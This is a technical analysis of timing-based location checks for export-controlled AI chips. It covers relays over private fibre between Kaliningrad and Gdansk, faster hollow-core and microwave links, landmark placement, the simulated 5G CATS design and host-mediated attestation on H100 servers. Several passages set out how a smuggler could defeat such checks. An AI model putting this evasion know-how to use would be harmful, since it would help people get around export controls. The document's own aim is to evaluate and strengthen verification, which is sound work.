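Slowing the ping does not make the signed reply arrive sooner. Even over perfect fibre, a signed reply from Shanghai through Tokyo takes at least 21.5 ms to reach Osaka, more than twice the 9.57 ms limit. The verifier should apply that limit to the total delay whether or not the ping and signature times match. A mismatch is still a good reason to inspect one slow chip before another.

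## A chip in Kaliningrad behind a private line to Gdansk

The relay in Tokyo had to fetch its answers from Shanghai, 1,760 km away, which added plenty of delay for the verifier to detect. IAPS also describes a case with a much shorter distance, in which a Russian company runs a chip in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave on the Baltic coast, and wants it to appear to be in Gdansk, Poland, about 100 km away. If a relay in Gdansk forwards the challenge to the chip through fibre, the extra leg adds only about 1 ms to the round trip.

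The true distance is closer to 125 km, which is roughly the straight-line distance between the two city centres and the length implied by IAPS's estimate of the cost of a private line between them. At that distance, the relay adds 1.25 ms.

Honest connections vary by more than the delay this relay adds. WonderNetwork's and Microsoft's figures for the round trip between Tokyo and Osaka differ by about 4 ms. If a time limit allowed 4 ms of slack, a relay three times as long as the one to Kaliningrad could go undetected.

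A landmark in Warsaw could not distinguish Gdansk from Kaliningrad even with perfect timing, because both cities are about 280 km away. The nearest Russian territory is about 235 km from Warsaw, so a limit tight enough to exclude it would also reject every chip in Gdansk.

A landmark in Gdansk works better. If an honest chip in the city answers in 0.79 ms, as the GPU nearest to a measuring device did in Alpay and Alpay's test, a limit of, say, 1.2 ms would separate it from a chip in the city of Kaliningrad, whose reply through fibre takes at least 1.25 ms. But the Russian border is closer. It crosses the Vistula Spit, a long sandbar, about 65 km from Gdansk, and a signal can travel that far and back through fibre in 0.65 ms, less time than the honest chip needed. A verifier may reasonably judge that nobody would build a data center on a sandbar, but the timing doesn't prove it.

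### What a private line changes

IAPS estimates that leasing one strand of unused fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month, or $7,800 to $117,000 a month for the 78 miles (about 125 km) between Gdansk and Kaliningrad. Spread over 10,000 chips, even the higher figure is less than $12 per chip per month. IAPS expects that many of the companies and governments concerned already lease some private fibre, in which case the challenges and replies would add almost nothing to their costs. The estimate assumes that a suitable cable crosses this border and that its owner would lease out a strand, which is less certain than the price.

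A private line can be much faster than the public internet, where traffic between neighbouring cities often travels to a distant exchange point and back because that is where their networks connect. If traffic between Gdansk and Kaliningrad went through Warsaw and Moscow, it would cover about 2,500 km each way, and the round trip would take at least 25 ms. A verifier who pinged servers in Kaliningrad from Gdansk would never see a faster reply and might conclude that a 10 ms limit was safe, even though a chip on a straight private line would answer in 1.25 ms.

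A fitted curve fails here as it did with the private line between Moscow and New York. If detours through Warsaw caused the curve for landmarks in northern Poland to allow only 40 km per millisecond of round trip, instead of the physical limit of 100 km, it would place the Kaliningrad chip within 50 km of Gdansk, an area entirely inside Poland.

Gondree and Peterson explicitly assumed that no such line exists. According to IAPS, other researchers often make the same assumption without stating it, and none has calculated how far an attacker could shift an estimate by violating it. Signal speed does limit the shift. If the attacker uses ordinary fibre, the true distance can be at most 2.5 times the curve's figure, because 2.5 is the ratio of the two speeds in this example.

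When a verifier combines measurements from several landmarks, a faster line shrinks all the circles. IAPS expects this to move the estimate towards the side where most of the landmarks are. The region also gets smaller, so the result looks more precise. Discarding large regions catches some attackers who add delay, but it doesn't help against an attacker who removes it.

The verifier can avoid all this by ignoring the curve and calculating the limit from the speed of light in fibre. Detours on the public internet then no longer matter, but the attacker may have a link faster than fibre.

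### Links faster than ordinary fibre

A material's refractive index is the factor by which it slows light. *Protection Switching in Hybrid Hollow-Core and Single-Mode Fiber Networks* (2026) gives an index of 1.468 for standard glass fibre and about 1.0003 for hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air.

Light travels at 204 km per millisecond in fibre with a refractive index of 1.468, slightly faster than the rounded figure of 200 that IAPS uses. The difference matters when the margin is thin. In the Osaka example, a 9.57 ms limit was just enough to exclude Chinese territory 957 km away. At 204, a reply from there could arrive in 9.37 ms over perfectly straight, ordinary fibre and pass the check.

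Hollow-core fibre carries signals much faster than standard glass fibre. In a Chinese test, a signal travelled 1,000 km in 3.43 ms, or about 292 km per millisecond, which is 97% of the speed of light in a vacuum, according to Global Times' *China completes world’s 1st 1,000-km bidirectional transmission test with hollow-core fiber* (2026). Physics World reported a similar gain for a University of Southampton fibre, which carries signals 45% faster than standard glass.

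Microsoft has installed hollow-core fibre in several of its cloud regions since 2023, and a commercial hollow-core line for financial firms connects Shenzhen with Hong Kong. The Shenzhen line shows that short cross-boundary links are practical, though it wouldn't help a smuggler because US chip controls treat Hong Kong like the mainland.

Most routes still have no hollow-core fibre. *Ten years to scale hollow-core fiber* (Kendall, 2026) reports that the analyst firm CRU Group expects large-scale adoption to take years because of cost and limited production. On a single route, though, the price of the fibre may not be the main obstacle. *Hollow-Core Fiber in Direct-Detection Optical Networks* (Saber and Jiang, 2026) calculates that cable makes up only 5–10% of the cost of building a line outdoors. *When Less is More* (Tornatore, 2026) finds that operators can get much of the benefit by upgrading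 selected parts of a network. Hollow-core fibre is therefore likely to appear first on a few valuable routes, which matters to verifiers because a relay needs only one.

Financial traders have for years used an even faster kind of link, made of chains of microwave towers. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs the chains between a data center near Chicago and three in New Jersey from public radio licences. The fastest chain to one of the New Jersey sites, 1,186 km away, had 25 towers and an estimated one-way delay of 3.962 ms, compared with about 3.955 ms for light in a straight line. The estimate leaves out the delay added by equipment in the towers, but measurements on another route are also close to the limit. The *Media Timeline* of McKay Brothers, a company that builds these networks, gives a measured delay of under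 1.754 ms between exchanges in New Jersey and Ontario, roughly 520 km apart.

Bad weather weakens microwave signals, especially over long hops, but it does not make the links useless. Duke Today's *web surfing feels instantaneous* (2022) describes tests in which a traders' network stayed faster than fibre even in rain. Geography is a greater limit, because the towers need a clear line of sight. Bhattacherjee and colleagues treat hops of more than 100 km as too inefficient, so a chain cannot cross a wide sea. *McKay Brothers*, an entry in the exchange operator CME Group's list of suppliers, includes private bandwidth between Tokyo and Shanghai, but that service presumably runs mostly through undersea fibre.

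IAPS also mentions satellites that communicate by laser. Such links are fast over long distances but slow over short ones, because the signal has to travel up to the satellite and back down. A satellite at 550 km, a common height for communications satellites, becomes faster than perfectly straight fibre only when the two ends are a little over 1,000 km apart.

The times below assume the straightest possible path and leave out all equipment delays.

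| Link | Speed | Round trip, 125 km | Round trip, 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fibre | 204 km/ms | 1.22 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Hollow-core fibre | 292 km/ms | 0.86 ms | 6.9 ms |
| Microwave chain | 299 km/ms | 0.84 ms | 6.7 ms |
| One satellite, 550 km up | 300 km/ms | 7.4 ms | 10.1 ms |

A hollow-core or microwave link between Kaliningrad and Gdansk saves less than 0.4 ms over ordinary fibre, but that is enough to get under a 1.2 ms limit. IAPS thinks the time spent switching between media might make such links unworkable. The traders' networks also switch between fibre and radio at each end and are still faster than fibre over hundreds of kilometres, though the switching time would take up more of the gain on a route this short.

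### A limit based on the vacuum speed

No link can beat a time limit calculated from the speed of light in a vacuum. For a landmark in Gdansk, the limit that excludes the city of Kaliningrad is 0.83 ms, so the honest chip that answers in 0.79 ms barely passes. The limit that excludes all of Russia, including the sandbar, is 0.43 ms, which is too short for the same chip to pass.

IAPS roughly guessed that honest chips might fail such checks more than half the time. But the failure rate must depend heavily on where the landmarks are, because an honest signal travels through slow, indirect fibre while the limit assumes a perfect link. If the landmark is nearby, the limit leaves time for the extra delay.

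The distance at which an honest chip can still pass is easy to estimate. Let T be the time limit, s the signing time, and k the length of the cable route divided by the straight-line distance. An honest chip passes if its straight-line distance from the landmark is no more than

x = 100 × (T − s) / k

with x in kilometres and the times in milliseconds. The 100 is the distance that a signal in fibre can cover, out and back, in one millisecond.

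A landmark in Seoul is about 390 km from China across the Yellow Sea. Light in a vacuum makes that round trip in 2.6 ms, so this is the time limit for a reply. If cable routes are 1.5 times as long as the straight line and signing takes no time, an honest chip can be up to 173 km from the landmark. If signing takes 1 ms, only 1.6 ms is left for travel, and the maximum distance falls to 107 km. A verifier who knew that no chip could sign in less than 1 ms could add that millisecond to the limit and restore the 173 km range.

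A limit based on fibre speed would be 3.9 ms, and chips up to 260 km away could pass, again leaving out signing time. Using the vacuum speed instead cuts this distance by a third and the area each landmark covers by more than half, so a verifier would need about two and a quarter times as many landmarks to cover the same territory.

Even 173 km may be optimistic, because real routes can be worse than 1.5 times the straight line. Busan is about 325 km from Seoul, so a round trip through straight fibre would take 3.25 ms. Microsoft reported a median of 10 ms between its data center regions in the two cities in mid-2024. If a chip in Busan answered Seoul in 10 ms, the fibre speed would only place it within 1,000 km of Seoul, a circle that includes Beijing and Shanghai, so Busan needs its own landmark.

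North Korea is a much harder case. Its border is about 38 km from Seoul, which gives a vacuum limit of 0.25 ms. With the same indirect routes, an honest chip would have to be within 17 km of the landmark even if signing took no time. If signing took 0.2 ms, the chip would have to be within about 3.5 km. If signing took 1 ms and the verifier made no allowance for it, no chip could pass, even in the same room as the landmark. The heavily guarded border is probably a better safeguard than the timing, since very few companies could obtain a private line across it.

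The landmark should be as close to the chip as possible. Moving it away from the border allows a looser limit, because restricted territory is then farther away, but usually makes it harder for an honest chip to meet that limit. For each kilometre that the landmark moves away from both the chip and the border, the limit rises by 0.0067 ms, while the honest round trip grows by 0.015 ms if routes are 1.5 times as long as the straight line.

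The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, tells supporters of proposed chip security legislation that ping-based checks can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). That would be precise enough in Tokyo, but an 80 km circle around Seoul reaches well into North Korea, and one around Gdansk reaches Russia.

### Denser landmarks

IAPS suggests placing many landmarks close to where chips are supposed to be, in several places within each city of interest. The unsigned design outline based on the IAPS report prioritizes the borders between South and North Korea and between Taiwan and China. It also recommends data centers that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers, because a detour through another company's private network can add delay.

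Placing a landmark in the same city as the relay is the most useful response to a private line, because it shortens the honest chip's delay without shortening the distant chip's. The relay then has almost no delay left to save on its way to the landmark. No amount of spending can reduce the delay on the cross-border leg below the time light would take to cover the distance in a vacuum.

The cost seems manageable. Avellar puts a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $2.5 million would pay for more than 380 landmarks at IAPS's highest estimate for running one server, and IAPS thinks only several dozen are necessary. But IAPS warns that more landmarks, especially near or inside hostile territory, give an attacker more machines to break into.

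For sites very close to a border, the design outline suggests adding satellite positioning with authenticated signals, such as those from Europe's Galileo system, which would require the owner to install an antenna. Authentication would prevent forged signals, but IAPS notes that even protected signals may be open to replay, depending on the design. An antenna in Gdansk could pick up genuine signals and send them down the same private line to Kaliningrad, so the antenna, like the timing check, needs a secure connection to the chip.

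### Inspecting the route

Besides route tracing, IAPS suggests asking internet providers and exchange points how the traffic reached them. These checks could expose a chip whose messages arrive from an unexpected network or country.

They are much less useful against a relay with a private line behind it. The public path from the landmark ends at the relay, in an ordinary data center in Gdansk. The line from the relay to Kaliningrad isn't part of the public internet, so the routers on the public path have no record of it. IAPS lists detecting private fibre as an open research question.

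Physical records are more promising. A cable has to enter the building somewhere, and the owner of a leased strand has a contract with a customer. Microwave links are easier to trace through public records. Bhattacherjee and colleagues could map whole trading networks because American licences list the coordinates of the towers. A 125 km chain would need at least one tower between its ends, and at least part of the chain would have to be in Poland. A verifier would depend on the Polish authorities and the companies that own the cables for comparable records, so this would be an investigation rather than an automatic check.

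### Chip registries

A registry records each chip's identity, its owner and where it is supposed to be. IAPS argues that this makes deception much harder because the smuggler needs chips registered near their real location. A chip registered in Canada can't plausibly answer from South Africa, however good its private line. But a registry doesn't rule out a chip registered in Gdansk and running in Kaliningrad.

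A verifier could still use the registry to list the chips within, say, 200 km of restricted territory, where that case might arise, and check them more often. It could also compare the number of chips registered at a site with the size of the building. Avellar notes that an inspector who finds a facility too small for the chips it supposedly houses has good reason to suspect a violation, even without a list of serial numbers. A relay server takes up little space, while thousands of AI chips need several rooms and a large power supply. A smuggler could fill the rooms with replicas, but replicas do not draw power or sign challenges, so Avellar recommends that inspectors check that the equipment works.

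### Can proxies defeat the check?

The design outline says that VPNs, proxies and added delay "cannot defeat" location verification, because they typically make replies slower. This is true of a relay if the time limit is based on signal speed and the distance to the border. But the outline also recommends converting delays to distances with a curve fitted to pings on the public internet, and a private line can be much faster than those pings.

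The outline concedes that private fibre and satellite links could make a chip appear closer, but argues that they require considerable resources and specialised knowledge, and that checks on the route might reveal them. If IAPS's prices are even roughly right, the resources are no great obstacle for an organisation that can afford thousands of AI chips. The route checks miss the private part of the path. In September 2026, Avellar still listed private fibre among the ways to evade these checks, and gave registries and dense landmarks as the remedies.

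IAPS is more cautious than the outline. It compares an imperfect location check to a spam filter, which is worth having because it stops careless attempts even though skilled senders get through. That comparison seems fair for a check with a loose limit near a border. A limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum is much stronger, since no proxy can return a signed reply faster than light. But it is hard to get honest chips to meet that limit, which in Gdansk means answering within 0.43 ms.

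## A landmark at the data center: the 5G CATS relay simulations

A landmark in the same city shortens the honest chip's path, but the reply must still pass through the host computer, the data center's network and an internet provider. Each adds a variable delay, and the owner usually controls the first two. In November 2026, Rajaraman and colleagues at Texas A&M University proposed a design called 5G CATS that avoids all three. Each AI chip would have its own 5G radio and answer challenges through a small private cell (the area served by one base station) at the data center. The researchers simulated how well this would expose relays over distances of up to 2,500 km.

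### Why the radio and the key share a package

In this design, one tamper-resistant package contains the GPU, the 5G radio, the circuit that holds the keys, and an interlock that can stop the GPU from computing. The cell's operator is a licensed carrier or another independent company, never the chip's owner. The landmark server sits beside the cell's core equipment, which connects the base station to other networks.

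If the radio were on a separate card in the server, the owner could leave the card in Gdansk, attached to the right cell, and extend its connection to a GPU in Kaliningrad. The carrier would see nothing unusual, and the landmark could detect the move only from the added delay. Putting everything in one package leaves no such connection to extend. The owner can still relay the chip's traffic, but has to pick it up over the air and feed it into the real cell at the other end.

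A check works as follows:

1. During set-up, the chip and the landmark use their long-term keys to agree on a session key.
2. At a random moment, the landmark sends a challenge through the cell.
3. The chip encrypts a reply with the session key. The reply contains a packet number, the chip's identity and the identity of the cell it is using.
4. The landmark checks the encryption, the packet number, the cell and the round-trip time.

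The chip encrypts each reply with a session key that only it and the landmark hold, so a valid reply has to come from inside the package even though the chip doesn't sign it. Encryption takes about 10 microseconds, the time a signal needs to travel through one kilometre of relay and back.

### How carrier records turn a fake cell into a relay

A smuggler could set up a base station next to the chip in Kaliningrad and broadcast the identity of the approved cell in Gdansk. The chip, working as designed, would then include that identity in its reply. Rajaraman and colleagues therefore have the landmark compare the reply with the carrier's record of where the chip is connected.

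The fake base station can't create such a record because it has no certificate to register with the carrier. The chip's traffic has to go through the real base station in Gdansk to appear in the records under the approved cell. The fake base station is then one end of an ordinary relay, which the landmark can test for by timing. The comparison happens after the reply arrives, so it doesn't add to the measured time.

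The carrier can also supply the time each device's radio signal takes to reach the base station, which the station tracks so that transmissions from different devices line up. If a smuggler sent the raw radio signal through a long fibre, this time would be far too long for a small cell. The simulated relay leaves it normal, so detection depends entirely on the landmark's own timing.

Carrier records would not be enough without the timing, because a relay through the real cell produces a genuine record. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that his team had found that methods that estimate a chip's location from its network connections were not secure enough. Only physical inspections and timed checks met all four of the team's criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

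### Waiting for an upload slot

A 5G cell divides time into slots, and many cells reserve some slots for downloads and others for uploads. A device with data to send usually can't use the next upload slot, because it must first ask the base station for permission and then wait for a message that assigns it a time and a frequency (Larrañaga, Lucas-Estañ et al., 2023, *An open-source implementation and validation of 5G NR Configured Grant for URLLC*).

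Rajaraman and colleagues compared two versions of the cell. Their "default 5G" cell resembles the service on most public networks, which favours large downloads. Its slots last 1 ms, with a pair of upload slots every 10 ms. The other cell imitates low-latency 5G, which carriers can offer to factories and other customers who need quick, reliable responses. Its slots last 0.25 ms, with an upload slot every 1.25 ms. It resends lost data at most once, while the default cell can resend it up to three times.

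For each version, the team generated 20 cell realizations, meaning 20 random variations of the radio conditions, and ran 1,000 checks in each. Every cell had one chip, 300 m from the base station with a clear line of sight, and no other traffic. These are the results without a relay:

| | Low-latency 5G | Default 5G |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest round trip | 3.11 ms | 17.11 ms |
| Median round trip | 3.92 ms | 40.25 ms |
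| Time limit | 5.72 ms | 56.40 ms |
| Spread (time limit minus fastest) | 2.60 ms | 39.28 ms |

The upload accounts for 35.92 ms of the default cell's 40.25 ms median. Even the low-latency cell is slow compared with the 0.79 ms ping that Alpay and Alpay measured over a wired connection, but its delay is steady and its path doesn't cross the owner's equipment.

### How far a relay can reach

The researchers then added a relay between the chip and the cell and repeated the 20,000 checks at each of a series of lengths.

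| Relay length | Delay from fibre | Low-latency median | Low-latency rejected | Default median | Default rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 ms | 3.9 ms | 0.1% | 40.3 ms | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 2.5 ms | 6.4 ms | 98.8% | 40.3 ms | 0.1% |
| 500 km | 5 ms | 8.9 ms | 100% | 41.0 ms | 0.1% |
| 1,000 km | 10 ms | 13.9 ms | 100% | 45.9 ms | 0.4% |
| 2,000 km | 20 ms | 23.9 ms | 100% | 62.0 ms | 100% |

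On the low-latency cell, a 50 km relay failed only about 1% of checks. A 150 km relay failed 27%, and relays of 300 km or more failed every check. The median round-trip delay rose by 10 microseconds per kilometre, as expected for fibre.

On default 5G, a 500 km relay was almost undetectable. The landmark rejected only about half the replies at 1,500 km and did not reject all of them until 2,000 km. The relay's delay comes before the wait for an upload slot, so a shorter wait can offset it. Suppose an honest reply is ready 2 ms after the last upload slot and has to wait another 8 ms for the next. If a relay adds 5 ms, the reply is ready at 7 ms, waits only 3 ms and leaves in the same slot, so the landmark measures the same round-trip time.

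The formula for the hideable relay distance gives 260 km for the low-latency cell, which fits the simulation well. For default 5G it gives 3,928 km, almost twice the length at which every relayed reply failed. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this figure depends on the two fastest of 20,000 honest replies. Using the fastest 1% instead still gives 2,915 km.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the formula's assumption that a relay's delay simply adds to the round trip. The fastest 1% of honest replies on default 5G took about 27 ms or less. Under the formula, a 2,000 km relay would add 20 ms, bringing them to about 47 ms or less, which is within a 56.40 ms limit. About 200 replies should therefore have passed in 20,000 checks, but none did. The wait for an upload slot can absorb a delay, but it can also lengthen one, because a reply that just misses its slot has to wait for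 the next. This makes the formula unreliable for any connection that sends messages at fixed intervals.

Slot length matters even among faster cells. In the low-latency cell, the hideable distance given by the formula was 260 km with 0.25 ms slots, 499 km with 0.5 ms slots, and 973 km with 1 ms slots. It fell to 165 km with 0.125 ms slots, but those require higher radio frequencies with a shorter range, so the researchers moved the chip to 100 m from the base station. The carrier chooses the slot length, and neither the chip nor the landmark can compensate for long slots.

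Distance between the landmark and the cell does much less harm. Adding 1,000 km of fibre there raised the time limit to 15.95 ms but left the spread at 2.62 ms, because it slowed every reply by about the same amount. But a private line could shorten that stretch, so it is safer to keep the landmark beside the cell's core equipment, as in the main simulation.

### A time limit at the 99.9th percentile

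The earlier examples based the time limit on the distance to restricted territory. Rajaraman and colleagues instead set it at the 99.9th percentile of honest delays, so one in a thousand honest replies arrives too late.

If signal speed were the only constraint, a 5.72 ms limit would allow a chip to be 572 km away through fibre. The formula gives a much shorter distance, 260 km, because it assumes that the relayed reply also has the usual wait at the real base station. Only the carrier's records ensure that the traffic goes through that base station, so if the records failed, the timing would also put a looser limit on the chip's distance.

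A percentile limit also guarantees false alarms. An honest chip that answers a challenge every minute would fail about 1.4 times a day. These failures would be harmless if the landmark simply tried again. However, PowerCATS, a design that Heinrich-Barna and colleagues published earlier in 2026, sends the challenges over the power line and erases a key inside the chip after a failed check. Without that key, the chip can't decrypt the code it needs to start up again.

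One honest reply in a thousand misses the limit, so if failures are independent, an honest chip has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. When Rajaraman and colleagues applied the erasure rule to their recorded round-trip times, it disabled 11 of the 20 honest chips on the low-latency cell and 9 of 20 on default 5G. The faster radio didn't help because the limit moves with the honest delays, so the same share of replies misses it.

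### Permission to compute that expires

5G CATS replaces erasure with an "execution lease". After each successful check, the landmark sends the chip a signed permission to compute until a certain time. If no new lease arrives before then, the interlock halts the GPU until the next successful check. The long-term keys always survive. A smuggler can't keep the GPU running by jamming the radio or cutting the cell's connection, because the lease then runs out.

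The idea of expiring permission predates this design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes operating licences that cover a fixed amount of computation or clock time, and whose renewal might depend on the chip reporting its location. It suggests that firmware updates might add these licences to existing chips. But a lease that stops the GPU would go beyond the proposed US Chip Security Act, which does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the text quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

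In the researchers' replay, where one successful check earned one lease, no honest chip stopped for longer than a single check. Even such short stops could be a nuisance in a large cluster. With 10,000 chips, about ten would miss the check in each round, and if all 10,000 were working on one training run, the rest might have to wait for those ten.

A lease covering three checks would solve this, because an honest chip would then stop only after three misses in a row, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening if misses are independent. But the longer lease would also make shorter relays more useful to smugglers. At 150 km, where 27% of replies fail, a smuggled chip would lose roughly a quarter of its computing time with single-check leases but only about 2% with three-check leases. At 250 km, where nearly every reply fails, it could compute less than 4% of the time even with three-check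 leases.

### Counting repeated misses

To catch the shorter relays, the landmark flags any chip that has missed the limit in nine or more of its last 1,000 checks. An honest chip should miss it about once in 1,000 checks. If the misses are independent, the chance of nine or more in a given set of 1,000 is about one in a million.

| Chips on low-latency 5G | Flagged within 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
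| Honest | 0 of 20 |
| Behind a 50 km relay | 14 of 20 |
| Behind a 100 km relay | 20 of 20 |
| Behind a 300 km relay | 20 of 20, within 9 checks |

With the 100 km relay, half the chips had reached nine misses by the 374th check. That takes a little over six hours at one check a minute and more than two weeks at one an hour. The 50 km relay missed in 0.95% of checks, just above the 0.9% that triggers a flag, so the researchers expect a longer run to catch more of those chips.

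With the 125 km fibre relay between Gdansk and Kaliningrad, the chip would pass most single checks, but repeated checks would expose it. A hollow-core line over the same route would count as only about 86 km of ordinary fibre in the simulation. The landmark would probably still flag the chip, though the team did not report results for that distance. Across the 40 km between Seoul and North Korea, there would often be fewer than nine misses.

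For relays this short, the median reply time could reveal more than the number of misses. A 50 km relay adds half a millisecond to every reply, and Rajaraman and colleagues note that the medians on their low-latency cell were stable enough to tell a 50 km change from a 100 km one. The verifier would first have to know the median without a relay. This should be easy if someone moves the chip after months of normal replies, but not if the relay was there from the start.

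The low rate of false flags is uncertain. The team set the time limits using the same honest replies it used to test the rule, and it acknowledges that 20 chips are too few to measure how often the rule would wrongly flag a chip in practice. None of the honest chips missed more than four times, but they were tested on an otherwise empty cell. On a busy cell, congestion could slow many replies in a row, and an honest chip that missed 1% of its checks for a day would look just like one behind a 50 km relay.

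The researchers also leave it to whoever runs the system to decide what happens after a flag. If the landmark kept issuing leases to a flagged chip, the flag would only be a reason for an inspection.

### Radio or power line

Heinrich-Barna and Rajendran worked on both PowerCATS and 5G CATS. The two designs share much of their protocol, including the interlock and the rule that a valid reply must also arrive on time. They differ mainly in the link. PowerCATS uses power lines, where disturbances from appliances switching on and off make precise timing hard.

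Rajaraman and colleagues compare the designs by how far a landmark can be from an honest chip and still catch an attacker 3,000 km away. They assume the attacker has a perfect connection at the speed of light in a vacuum, with a round trip of 20 ms. The maximum distance is 1,410 km for the low-latency cell and 291 to 619 km for the published PowerCATS curves, depending on the settings. Default 5G fails even with the landmark beside the cell, because its 56.40 ms limit is far above the attacker's 20 ms.

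The power-line design has a one-way delay of 5.3 to 7.1 ms before the signal covers any distance, compared with 2.9 ms for 5G CATS. It then adds 7.6 to 10 microseconds per kilometre, compared with about 5 in fibre. A faster power-line version cuts the initial delay to 1.6 ms, but against a more distant attacker, 6,000 km away, it still reaches only 690 km, while 5G CATS reaches 3,370 km.

The comparison is between simulated results for 5G CATS and calculated figures for PowerCATS. The PowerCATS equations leave out queuing, so a real power-line system might do worse than they suggest. There is also no published test of PowerCATS with relays at different distances, so the 300 km result can't be compared with an equivalent for PowerCATS.

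### From a simulated cell to a real one

The low-latency results may be too pessimistic because the researchers' simulator lacks configured grants, which 5G CATS relies on. A configured grant is standing permission from a base station for a device to upload at certain times without asking first. In a trace of 20 checks on the low-latency cell, asking for permission and receiving it took 2.27 ms of a 3.65 ms median.

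Larrañaga and colleagues published an extension that adds configured grants to 5G-LENA, the same simulator. In their test with a single device and 0.25 ms slots, the average upload time fell from 1.90 to 0.25 ms. A follow-up to 5G CATS could use the extension, but a shorter upload narrows the slack only to the extent that the removed time varied from reply to reply.

Standing permissions use up radio capacity even when the device has nothing to send, and one cell at a data center might have to serve thousands of chips. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated only one device. When Larrañaga and colleagues had 15 sensors transmit at once over a narrow band, one way of sharing the slots gave eight of them access after 0.65 ms and the other seven only after 1.15 ms. That half-millisecond difference is equivalent to 50 km of relay distance. A verifier could allow for the difference if each chip always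 had the same place in the queue, but not if the order kept changing.

Another option is to issue each permission just before the chip needs it. *MAC-Gyver* (Elkael, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents a base station scheduler that learns when data is likely to arrive and grants an upload slot before the device requests one. This timing should be easy to predict for a location check, because a reply follows every challenge. On real radios with commercial devices, the scheduler cut the median round trip from about 20 to 10 ms, with 7% overhead.

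Those measurements are also a reason for some caution about the simulated times. With the 0.5 ms slots that Elkael and colleagues use, 99.9% of the simulated honest replies in the 5G CATS study arrived within 10.83 ms, whereas half the replies on the real cell took longer than about 10 ms even with the improved scheduler. The two cells had different settings, so the results don't contradict each other, but nobody has yet measured 5G CATS on a real cell. Rajaraman and colleagues say their figures might be too high or too low. Besides the missing grants, they assume perfect aiming of the radio beam and a clear view of the base station, which a GPU probably wouldn't have because it normally sits under a heat sink in a metal server case, among racks of other metal cases.

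The design also needs a 5G radio in the chip package, so it can't locate chips already in use, which don't have one. The owner's existing phone coverage wouldn't be enough either, because public networks almost always run default 5G, and large low-latency installations exist mainly in private industrial networks and a few trials. The simulated default cell is only one example, and a public cell with shorter slots would leave less slack than 39 ms. The carrier check hasn't been simulated. If the carrier reported a change of cell late, a chip could keep receiving leases for a while after leaving the approved site.

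Rajaraman and colleagues leave open how to keep the owner from interfering with the calibration of the time limit. If the owner could slow the replies by 2 ms while the verifier was collecting its honest sample, the limit would rise by 2 ms, and another 200 km of relay could later go undetected. If a chip was already abroad on its first day, the relay's delay could become part of its normal record. As one remedy, the carrier could calibrate each cell with its own test device before the owner's chips arrive and repeat the test whenever it changes the cell's settings.

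## The host computer as intermediary: signed replies from an H100 server

Unlike 5G CATS, a check over the ordinary network could start with the chips data centers already have. Someone has tried this on the H100, an Nvidia GPU covered by the export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the demonstration as successful and reports that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's machines. Avellar calls the prototype "rudimentary" and notes that Nvidia has since confirmed it is developing its own version.

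Neither account names the team, gives the measured delays or explains exactly what the GPU signed. The demonstration shows that an H100 can take part in such a check, but not how far away the chip could be and still pass.

Renting landmarks from a cloud company saves time and money, as Transformer points out, but probably makes the timing less steady. A shared machine may be busy when the reply arrives, and the messages also cross the cloud company's own network. The added delay would cause more false alarms but no false passes.

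The missing detail about the signature matters more, because what the GPU signs and when it signs determine whether the demonstration is a sound location check or one that a single server in the right country could pass without any GPU.

### What passes through the host

A data center GPU normally has no network connection of its own, so the landmark's challenge arrives at the host computer's network card. Software on the host passes the challenge to the GPU's driver, which sends it over the server's internal wiring to the GPU. The GPU signs it with the device key, and the signature returns the same way. The owner controls every part of that path except the GPU.

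Commercial attestation already uses the host computer as an intermediary. Intel's Trust Authority service checks evidence from Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs, which software on the host collects and sends in. The evidence covers the GPU's firmware and whether its confidential computing mode, which protects a customer's data during processing, is switched on. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that it contains nothing about location, so a GPU's attestation is equally valid whether the GPU is in Shanghai or Tokyo.

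The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, tells critics that the location software would be "transparent and controlled by the chip's owner". That is a reasonable answer to fears of a backdoor, but the owner's control also means that a verifier can't rely on anything the software itself computes.

The anonymous design outline based on the IAPS report therefore gives the host a very limited role. Most AI chips can't run the whole check themselves, so the host's main processor (CPU) has to do it for them, but it should only pass on messages that the GPU has signed. The outline also requires that the CPU be unable to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely. Preventing remote use is harder, because the GPU can't detect whether a request to sign a number came from the next slot or from another country, and only the timing can show this.

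### Three ways to time an answer

In the safest design, the device key signs every timed challenge. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes such a check, in which the chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark before the timing starts.

The device key can instead be used only once, to certify a session key that the host keeps in its memory and uses to answer the timed challenges. Engineers have good reasons to like this design. It works much as encrypted internet connections normally do, it leaves the GPU free for other work, and it adds almost no overhead even with 20 measurements for each of several landmarks.

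The landmark could also time a plain echo of its random number and accept the GPU's signature on that number later. This keeps the slow signing step out of the measurement.

Suppose the landmark is in Tokyo, as recommended earlier, with a time limit of 10.8 ms. The host is also in Tokyo and answers in 0.8 ms, but the GPU is in Shanghai, and the round trip there by fibre takes at least 17.6 ms. Signing takes 0.2 ms.

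| Design | Secret needed for the timed reply | Timed reply with the GPU in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| GPU signs every challenge | Device key, inside the GPU | 18.6 ms, fails |
| Host answers with a session key | Session key, in the host's memory | 0.8 ms, passes |
| Host echoes, GPU signs later | None | 0.8 ms, passes |

When the GPU signs every challenge, extra distance adds delay whether the owner puts it between the landmark and the host or between the host and the GPU. In the other two designs, the timed message never has to reach the GPU, so the result is an accurate distance bound only for the host.

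With the echo, the late signature proves that the GPU eventually received the number. The verifier could also set a deadline for the signature, but if that deadline is tight enough to exclude Shanghai, the signature alone tests the location and the echo is unnecessary.

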